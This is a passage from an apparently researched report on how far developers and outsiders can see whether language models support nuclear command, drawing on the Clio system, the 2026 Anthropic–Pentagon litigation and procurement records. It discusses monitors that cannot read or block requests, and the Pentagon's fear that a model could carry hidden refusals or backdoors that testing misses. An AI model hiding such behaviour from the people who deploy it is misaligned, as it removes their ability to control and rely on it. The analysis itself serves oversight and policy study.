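4. The system removes groups that contain too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users.
5. A model grades each remaining description for privacy from 1 to 5, to catch identifying details that slipped through earlier.

The original system also arranges the groups into a hierarchy so that staff can browse from broad topics to narrow ones. They might discover, for example, that a surprising amount of traffic is requests to summarize news about foreign armed forces, even though nobody had written a classifier to detect such requests.

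Removing small groups, however, seriously limits Clio's ability to find a single secret user. If a planning cell had 30 conversations comparing strike options, those conversations would either be removed with their small group or end up in a larger one called something like "military analysis and wargaming". The privacy protection is meant to do this, because a group that small could reveal who is in it. Clio can show that a kind of use is common, but it is poorly suited to showing that one important office depends on the model. It also needs access to the conversations.

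Its protections aren't perfect, either. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges that identifying details could survive several stages if the safeguards fail in related ways. It also warns of "group privacy" violations, in which a summary reveals something sensitive about a community without naming anyone. Intelligence agencies would have a similar worry, because a description such as "questions about fuel deliveries to mobile missile units in one region" would tell a foreign government what somebody was watching, even without names.

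### Complete logs without a known purpose

Even a developer that kept every log and could read them all might not be able to tell what a request was for. For example, a request to summarise twelve sensor reports in 200 words, with unusual readings first, might come from a missile-warning office, a training exercise, or an engineer looking for a faulty satellite part. The request and the answer would be the same in each case.

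Other parts of the log may narrow this down. The integrator's instructions might refer to watch officers, or the reports might carry a military unit's name. An account that became busy minutes after each foreign missile test would also give an investigator good reason to look closer. But a contractor that wants to keep its client secret can write general instructions, remove markings from documents and send routine traffic around the clock. Even a contractor that isn't trying to hide anything may write general instructions because it sells the same product to hospitals and insurers.

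A developer reading logs can also mistake a hypothetical request for real government use. A request for advice to the commander of STRATCOM during a Russian attack is probably from a student, a novelist or a researcher running an experiment like Payne's. The people who really advise that commander have little reason to tell the model who they are.

The log ends when the host sends the answer, so it can't show who acts on the sensor summary, which matters most. The summary may then pass from office to office without any further request to the model. To trace it, an investigator would need the customer's emails, document histories and meeting records, which are far more sensitive than the prompts. Full logs would still be useful after an accident, because investigators could work backwards from the assessment to the request, which is much easier than working forwards from a hundred million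 requests.

### Visibility against privacy and secrecy

Customers have good reasons to object to developers keeping more of their data. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers in fields including banking, healthcare, law and the public sector. Many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Some must follow rules about who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports, so any reviewer has to be one of their own employees.

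Governments have an even stronger case. Most of a developer's reviewers lack clearance for classified reports, so showing them prompts that contain such reports could be a crime. The logs would also be a valuable target for spies, and they would be outside the government's control. Thirty days of questions from an intelligence office would reveal which units it watches, what it doesn't know and what it fears. For a nuclear state, that risk could easily outweigh whatever safety the developer's monitoring added.

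Less intrusive monitoring has drawbacks too. Sending OpenAI only a category and a severity score protects the customer's content, but if the customer disputed an alert, OpenAI's staff would have little evidence to judge it by. If the customer keeps the logs, only the customer can reconstruct what happened after a failure. That seems reasonable if the customer has skilled people who actually review them. For classified work, the government already has to rely on its own staff, since Anthropic, for example, cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

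For many safety purposes, the developer may not need to see prompts or outputs. If it knew only that a particular version of its model supported missile-warning analysis, it could test that version for the task and send warnings about faults. The developer doesn't need a classifier or log to learn this, but someone on the customer's side has to be willing and allowed to disclose it.

### What developers tell the public

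Outsiders know less than developers do, and recent surveys suggest that developers share little of what they know. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they publish about their models, from training data to use after release. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell significantly, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect harder questions, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) added indicators on usage data and monitoring.

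Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found that open-weight developers tend to be more transparent overall, but that DeepSeek and Meta are "quite opaque" and that publishing weights does not guarantee transparency about downstream use. Open-weight developers may not know how their models are used, and may also be reluctant to say. Meta, for example, couldn't list the private networks that run Llama even if it wanted to.

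The index measures what companies disclose to the public, so a company with a low score may still know how its models are used. A company could also earn points for publishing good statistics about chatbot use while knowing nothing about how its most sensitive customers use a classified copy of its model.

In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 organisations publicly document the impacts of their models. It found that several leading organisations are defining what to share and how, while much of the field lags behind. It observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that this alone cannot create public trust. But for nuclear command, private disclosure may be the most any government would accept, because a public list of the models in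 its warning offices would show an adversary which models to study for weaknesses.

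## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon reveal?

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, partly because officials feared that the company could alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. To challenge the decision in court, Anthropic had to show how little access it had. Companies seldom give sworn evidence about what they can see when a classified customer uses their products, so the case is probably the best public source on the subject, though it contains very little about nuclear weapons.

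### Two restrictions and a hypothetical missile

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role in deploying Claude on Pentagon systems ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect certain kinds of intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court mentions no rule about nuclear command. If there was none, an office that used Claude to summarise reports for STRATCOM would not have needed to ask for an exception.

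In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model "for all lawful uses", a condition it later set for its AI contracts in general. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

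The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a hypothetical missile attack on the United States had come up in these talks. According to a defence official, the Pentagon asked whether it could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming intercontinental missile, and Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic denied that he had said this, and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

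The court's account of the talks does not mention a missile. The nearest thing is a sworn statement by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated for the Pentagon. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Michael may have been describing the same exchange. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage policy itself.

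Having to make a phone call during a missile attack would be a poor arrangement, but it isn't clear that anyone would have to call. An interceptor destroys a missile, not people, and a program that helps officers choose which interceptor to fire may be neither lethal nor autonomous under the policy. An argument about what the Pentagon would be allowed to do with Claude also isn't evidence that anyone had connected Claude to missile defence.

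By calling to request an exception, the Pentagon would have told Anthropic what it wanted to do. Under a contract that allowed all lawful uses, the Pentagon would have no reason to call.

### The question to Palantir

In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. News outlets later reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's platform. Officials told reporters that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude had been used, and they took the question as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic denied raising concerns with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

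The court record is vaguer. Michael wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, although their contract with the main contractor clearly permitted it. In a later sworn statement, he said he meant a comment by an Anthropic executive to a supplier of operational support software. Lin does not name the executive, the supplier or the operation. The description fits Palantir and the raid, but that connection comes from the press.

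Lin found nothing in the record about what the comment meant. The executive might have doubted that Claude could do the job, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Both sides accept that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against Anthropic, that the company did not object to how the Pentagon had used Claude in that case.

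A different court, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, later took a less charitable view. It described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court thought the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as expected.

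If the officials' account is accurate, it is good evidence that Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude, whatever the executive's motive for asking. A company that could read the Pentagon's prompts, or even a list of the operations that relied on Claude, would not have needed to ask a contractor whether the military had used it. In Anthropic's own account, which describes routine technical discussions with partners, the company also learned about its model's use from others.

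In his memorandum, Michael gave Anthropic's comment to the contractor as one of the reasons for treating the company as a security threat. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to ask their contractors what the government does with a model, even though asking is one of the few ways they can find out about classified work.

### What Anthropic could see and change

Most of the technical evidence comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Lin relied mainly on Ramasamy for what happens once a model is on the Pentagon's systems:

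- Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts.
- It cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it as a company would patch ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it.
- A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change an answer.
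- The usage policy is purely a contractual limit. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

Anthropic has much less control over the version of Claude that military and intelligence agencies use than over the commercial version. On the commercial version, its safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

The risk scores are an exception to the general lack of records. Someone on the government's or contractor's side can presumably read them, though Lin does not say who, or what kinds of risk they measure. They might help an official investigator after an accident, but they would probably be as weak as developers' own classifiers at detecting use in nuclear command.

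The Pentagon also knows things about Claude that Anthropic does not. Before the Pentagon approves a new version, it and outside cloud providers each carry out security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of baseline models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and only responds to the feedback it receives. According to Ramasamy, the feedback on Claude's performance had always been positive. That is somewhat reassuring, but users can't report errors they haven't noticed. If the tests included tasks from nuclear planning or missile warning, Anthropic would know only if the Pentagon told it.

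Ramasamy's evidence deserves considerable weight, though no independent engineer inspected the systems for the court. Anthropic also had a strong interest in showing that it had no access, because access was what the Pentagon said it feared. But the Pentagon runs those systems, wanted to win the case, and could have contradicted Ramasamy if he was wrong. It offered no evidence against him, and even used his description of the tests in its own argument. It had also begun an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, looking for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim that the audit had found any.

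However, the evidence covers only Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, as things stood when the parties gave it. Agencies that used the ordinary commercial version had a different arrangement, and other developers may have negotiated greater or lesser access.

### The fear of a supplier's veto

The talks broke down quickly. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation the same day and signed the formal papers on 3 March.

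Michael's four-page memorandum gives the reasons. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's lines. He also wrote that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that was controlled by a hostile party and possibly had hidden biases or backdoors.

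The government stopped pressing the first of these concerns during the litigation. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that real-time access had never been the true concern. They said the worry was that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance".

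This second fear is more serious. A developer decides in training what a model will refuse to do, and nobody can determine those decisions by inspecting the finished weights. Testers can only try out situations and see how the model responds. It might answer thousands of test prompts normally and then refuse in an unusual situation that nobody thought to test. For a missile-warning office, a refusal in the first minutes of an attack could be as bad as a crash. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

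Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes the Pentagon's case without accusing Anthropic of planning sabotage. In his view a company is free to criticise the government or to turn down its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty that commanders face when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses". (He had also filed a brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit.)

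Lin gave several answers to the fear of a doctored model. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version and tests each one on the kinds of task it will be used for. It offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Many other suppliers of military software could also try to hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

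Lin's points count strongly against the claim that Anthropic in particular was dangerous. They are weaker evidence that tests can find every hidden refusal, but nobody had to prove that in this case. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, and the Pentagon could not fully see what Anthropic had trained into it, so each had to rely on a contract and on what the other chose to disclose.

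### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws at once, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. The laws use similar words but differ in whom they cover and what that person might do.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
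| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a covered product |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force, request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, such as malicious code, and not at a company that openly insists on its contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, instead of the intelligence official required by the rules. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism,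 and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

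In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they reasoned that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. They considered the company's motive irrelevant because the law looks only at what a supplier does to a product's function. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk quotes him. He and Rao also rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public statements about AI policy.

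The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This is compatible with Lin's account of the facts, because Anthropic can offer the Pentagon a new model but can't install it.

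Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Her point about openness bears directly on the Pentagon's fear, because the two restrictions Anthropic defended were written in the contract, where officials could see them and either plan around them or refuse the product.

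On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its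 contractors' defence work.

The majority's reasoning could affect nuclear command even though the case was about other uses. A developer that wanted to keep its model out of launch decisions could prohibit this in its usage policy, but it couldn't check compliance on a closed network. It could also train the model to refuse such requests. A trained refusal is part of the model's weights and needs no connection to the developer, so it is one of the few controls that could still work behind an air gap. But Katsas counted this kind of training as manipulation. After this ruling, a developer that used it would risk exclusion from Pentagon work, at least if the Pentagon considered the use necessary. Katsas's concern also applies here, because a model trained to refuse launch decisions might refuse to help a warning officer work out whether an alarm was false.

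### Nuclear command in the court record

As Lin and the published accounts describe them, neither ruling indicates that Claude was used in nuclear command. The orders to remove Anthropic's products give some idea of where agencies had been using them, including in work funded by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which does not run the nuclear command system. Section 3252 protects systems used for the "command and control of military forces", which would include NC3, but the law's scope is not evidence of where Claude was running.

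The lack of any mention is only weak evidence that Claude was not used there. Lin notes that the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket, so a classified use would not have appeared in it. The record was also short, and the government wrote it to show that Anthropic could not be trusted, which did not require listing the offices that depended on Claude.

A narrower conclusion is much better supported. If the Pentagon had moved Claude Gov from an ordinary intelligence office to one that prepares warnings for STRATCOM, Anthropic's own systems would not have detected the change. The government or its contractors would have kept all the prompts, risk scores and test results, and the model would have worked as before. Anthropic might have found out from a contractor, a request for technical help or a newspaper.

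Excluding Anthropic also would not have removed its influence completely. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not have stopped a contractor with a general licence from using Claude to write software for a national security system. Under that designation, which Lin struck down, code written by Claude could have continued to enter the systems from which the Pentagon was removing the model. The Pentagon could forbid this separately, and its order under the other law bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work.

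## Can public records reveal a hidden integration?

Public records can often show that a government office bought a product, and sometimes that the product contains a language model. They rarely show who trained the model, and finding a record that places the model in a nuclear command post would take luck. The relevant facts are usually spread across several kinds of record, so an investigator has to connect them, and each connection is a guess until someone confirms it. The removal of Claude from American agencies in 2026 offers an unusual way to check such guesses, because officials had to find out where the model was and some talked about it.

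### Contracts and budgets

The US government publishes data on most of its contracts on two websites, USAspending.gov and SAM.gov. Each record gives the buyer, the seller, the amount, the dates and a short description. An investigator can search by company, by office or by phrases such as "nuclear command", then read later changes to the contract to see how the work developed. A record is strong evidence that the government agreed to pay a company, but weak evidence about the technology involved, because the description may be a single line such as "software licences and support". Classified contracts don't appear, and the Pentagon's unclassified ones appear about three months late.

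A main contractor also has to report its larger subcontracts, which could reveal a model developer behind an integrator. But this duty covers only first-tier subcontracts, so a subcontractor's own suppliers don't appear in the database. It also excludes general supply agreements that serve several contracts. An integrator's account with a model developer would often fit that description, so the database can legally omit it.

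A contract's price is a poor guide to its importance. The Department of Health and Human Services gave all its staff access to Claude in December 2025 under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Someone who sorted contracts by value would probably never reach that deal.

Budget documents cover the period before a contract. Every year the Pentagon sends Congress thousands of pages justifying each of its programmes. An investigator can trace a programme's number across several years to see when AI first appears in the text and how much money comes with it. This is good evidence of what officials intended. But secret programmes appear only as code names or lump sums, and an office that pays for a software subscription out of its running costs may not mention it separately.

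### Solicitations, job advertisements and product pages

Solicitations are often the best public evidence of what a system is for, since companies can't bid unless they know what the software is supposed to do. In its 2026 request for missile-threat software, for example, the Pentagon was specific about the alerts it wanted but left open whether the winning bidder would use a language model. A solicitation shows what the government wanted to buy, but the government may later change its mind or buy nothing.

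Job advertisements can fill in some of the technical detail. An advertisement from a contractor for an engineer with a Top Secret clearance and experience of language models, to work near STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska, is a useful lead. But the company may be recruiting for a contract it only hopes to win, or for another customer at the same base. Several advertisements that named the same programme and model would be much better evidence. Companies take advertisements down after a few weeks, so an investigator has to save copies.

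Integrators' product pages are more likely to name models, because customers want to know what they can choose from. Web archives show when a company added or dropped a model. But a page that offers Claude, GPT and Llama shows only what the product can run. A classified customer may have chosen any of them, or turned the feature off.

### Security approvals and AI inventories

An official has to approve the security of software before an agency can use it, and the government publishes a list of approved cloud services. The Pentagon grades these services by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. An approval shows that staff may use a service for information at that level, but it doesn't show whether anyone does.

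Approvals are also easy to misread. The table of military AI projects in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o as cleared for Top Secret use at level 6. Level 6 only covers information up to Secret, so the entry probably combines two separate approvals.

Federal AI use-case inventories come closer to what an investigator needs, because an entry may give the office, task and supplier together, which contract records rarely do. Civilian agencies must publish these inventories every year, usually as spreadsheets that anyone can search for a company's name. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* found two Claude chatbots in NASA's 2025 inventory, a pilot at one research centre and a planned system at another. Entries in the other inventories FedScoop searched included analytical reports at the Department of Commerce, a coding pilot at the Idaho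 National Laboratory, and document summaries at the border agency, where Anthropic was one of several suppliers.

The inventory rules exempt national security systems, and neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies have to publish an inventory. Nuclear command is therefore exempt almost by definition, so its absence from an inventory is not evidence of whether it uses AI.

The Pentagon has made internal lists of its AI projects, but in 2022 the Government Accountability Office criticised an early version for leaving out classified work. A complete list may exist by now, though officials have not said so publicly.

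### Requests, hearings, lawsuits and leaks

Anyone can ask an American agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. A request works best when it names a particular document, such as the statement of work attached to a contract. The agency can withhold classified information and trade secrets, or refuse to confirm that a record exists, and a reply can take years. STRATCOM has released parts of its instruction on missile warning, so it is possible to get some records about nuclear command this way.

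Congressional hearings produce public, searchable transcripts and written answers. Lying to Congress is a crime, so a definite statement by a commander deserves a good deal of trust, but most statements about AI, like General Cotton's on "AI/ML", are not definite. Members of Congress can ask for details in a closed session, but the public doesn't get that transcript.

Lawsuits sometimes make internal messages public. On 28 February 2026, for example, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, not weapons, refused a request to authorise Claude. Outsiders know this because the refusal ended up in the court file. Court records are a limited source, though, because investigators can't choose what lawsuits are about.

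The only public source on a classified use is often a person who has seen it. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes someone familiar with Claude's military work as saying that its main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports and summarise the findings. Readers can't check an anonymous source, who may know only one part of the organisation or want to influence a dispute. Such accounts are more convincing when several reporters hear the same thing from different people. Whistleblowers can also take classified concerns to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but those reports may stay secret even when they are correct.

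### Chinese procurement notices

The PLA advertises many of its less sensitive purchases online. Researchers collect the notices in bulk, search them for technical terms, and read the results in Chinese to remove false matches. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI-related contracts among tens of thousands of records from 2020. Their results predate the current language models, but the method would also work for a search on "DeepSeek" or "Llama".

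A procurement notice can identify the military unit and what it wants to buy, and an award notice may add the supplier. These notices are better evidence than a patent, which can be filed without a customer. However, the PLA has no reason to advertise purchases for its most secret systems, and it can restrict a procurement website to registered suppliers. A search of public notices is therefore much more likely to find a PLA office buying a tool for reading foreign news than one buying software for nuclear command.

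### From a contract to Claude

The table in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* is a good place to start tracing an American contract. It lists eight military initiatives and labels the use of language models in each as "explicit" or "inferred". The two "inferred" entries are the Maven Smart System and an extension of the Army's Vantage data platform, both from the contractor Palantir. The six "explicit" entries vary a lot. One is the clearance for GPT-4o, which only made a future deployment possible.

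Maven is the better case to follow because later evidence made it possible to check the inference. The Pentagon awarded Palantir the contract in May 2024. The award links a buyer, a company and a product, but not a model. According to the same table, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division began hosting Claude for classified work that November. It was reasonable to guess that Palantir would put Claude into its best-known military product, but the award couldn't prove it because it came six months before the hosting arrangement.

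Anthropic also had its own contract. Craig (2026), in *Is Claude A Supply Chain Risk?*, describes the July 2025 award as a two-year agreement to develop prototypes that advance national security, on which the government could spend up to $200 million. That description could include almost anything. The award was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible type of contract outside most procurement rules. Neither this contract, which identified the developer, nor the other, which identified the product, connected the two.

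The link between Maven and Claude came from people's statements in 2026. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) cites two people who said that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That alone would not show that Maven ran on Claude, because software written with Claude can run without it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) later quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the dispute, as saying on the record that all the Maven or Palantir work had "been transitioned months ago" from Anthropic to other suppliers. If so, Maven must have been using Claude before the move.

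| Step | Best public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon bought Maven from Palantir | Contract award, May 2024 | Documented |
| Maven used a language model | Michael's remarks | Inferred in 2025, confirmed in 2026 |
| The model was Claude | Michael's remarks and anonymous sources | Confirmed in 2026 |
| It was Claude Gov, the national security version | The Pentagon used Claude Gov through partners' platforms | Inferred |
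| STRATCOM staff used it | Maven serves the combatant commands, and STRATCOM is one | Weak inference |
| Its output informed nuclear command | None | Unknown |

The original inference was right, but confirming it took about two years and a political quarrel. The last two steps, which are the ones that matter for nuclear command, have no such confirmation.

The Defense Innovation Unit said openly that Thunderforge, a planning and wargaming project in the same table, would use large language models. The Pentagon planned to start with its Indo-Pacific and European commands and later extend the tool to every combatant command, which would include STRATCOM. But the table lists only the contractors (Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft), not the model, and the plan does not prove that STRATCOM received the tool.

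Tracing a summary to a particular model will probably get harder. CBS News reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. If so, anyone who found a language model there could guess whose it was. By September, Maven's users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and Michael said that each suited different missions. Proof that an office uses Maven therefore no longer shows an investigator which model wrote a given summary.

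### The New Republic's nuclear contracts

The New Republic uses similar methods to examine nuclear weapons. It cites government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, and concludes that the AI used against Iran "is now coming to the nuclear arsenal". Its main concern is "left of launch", which means stopping an enemy's missiles before they take off, by cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launchers.

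The policy documents support part of this claim. A 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy called for left-of-launch (pre-launch) methods in missile defence, and a review by the first Trump administration went further towards attacking missiles on the ground. As The New Republic describes them, both documents concern missile defence strategy, and neither is evidence that anyone planned to use a language model.

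The contracting evidence concerns Rhombus Power, which says its software helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan. The US Air Force gave Rhombus a $200 million contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making in defense and national security enterprises", a description that doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The New Republic also cites a trade magazine's report that Rhombus tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. That work is closer to nuclear warning, but the client may not be American, and software can track launches without a language model.

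The conclusion combines three facts: the Pentagon wants to stop missiles before launch, it pays a company for strategic AI, and that company monitors missiles. The conclusion is plausible, which is a good reason to request the Air Force contract's statement of work. The case would be much stronger if that document listed STRATCOM or a missile-warning office as a user.

The New Republic also reports that Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. It rightly doubts that this is good enough for nuclear decisions. But the percentage means little without the list of predictions, because easy ones can raise it. For example, a daily prediction that North Korea will not launch a missile that day would be right far more than 78 per cent of the time.

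### The removal of Claude as a census

In early March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Staff had to find the products before they could remove them, so the order in effect required a department-wide inventory. The results are mostly secret, but enough is public to judge how thorough the search could have been.

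Davies's memo covers systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, according to CBS News, and Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports that it gave such systems priority. No public account of a document comes closer to placing Claude near nuclear command, but an official who wanted a product removed from every sensitive system would list nuclear weapons first whether or not the product was there. The memo is therefore only slightly more consistent with Claude being in a nuclear system than with nobody having checked yet.

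Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical national security work with no workable alternative. A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for managing the risk. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer quoted by Financial Express, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". No list of these requests is public, though they would be the most useful documents of the episode because each would describe work the military thought it could not do without Claude.

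Civilian agencies moved faster. The internal messages that the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes give some idea of what they knew:

- The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", so officials knew of at least one contract in which Anthropic was a subcontractor. The department's chatbot, StateChat, relies on Palantir, which may have been the main contractor, but that is a guess.
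- The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It had given Claude to everyone less than three months earlier.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to "pause work" wherever they were using Anthropic's models. An agency with a complete list could have named the projects.
- The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools. A firewall can stop staff from reaching a known service without anyone knowing who used it, but it may miss a copy of Claude inside a contractor's product.

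Most of these agencies already had public inventories, from which reporters identified several uses within days. But an inventory lists what an agency uses, not what would stop working without it, which is what the health department's staff were trying to work out. Treasury seems to have had an easier time. A spokesman told FedScoop that about 100 engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and had switched without difficulty.

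On 26 March, a month after the president gave the order, the California court suspended it, so civilian agencies no longer had to finish their search. None of them appears to have published a final count.

The work took longer than planned at the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start replacing the tools in use against Iran. A contractor told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some users were stalling, and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended, which makes them less reliable sources on where it is used.

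On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that about 90 per cent had moved. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or contracts. Calculating a percentage requires a total, so the Pentagon presumably had a list by then, but it would not include systems that nobody had found. On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also carries that statement.

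People familiar with the matter, however, told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before for intelligence work and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report. Several of them also said that Claude was embedded in Maven, which Michael had described as finished months earlier. The sources may have been describing the older set-up, or Michael may have been wrong. Either way, half a year after the order to remove Claude, well-placed people disagreed about whether it was still in the Pentagon's main intelligence platform.

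The search also could not have covered everything. Code that Claude had already written is nearly impossible to identify afterwards, and private accounts don't appear in any official list. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they pay for Claude and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official may have meant personal work, but saving that much time would tempt people to use private accounts for government work too.

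### Illustration: estimating what the search missed

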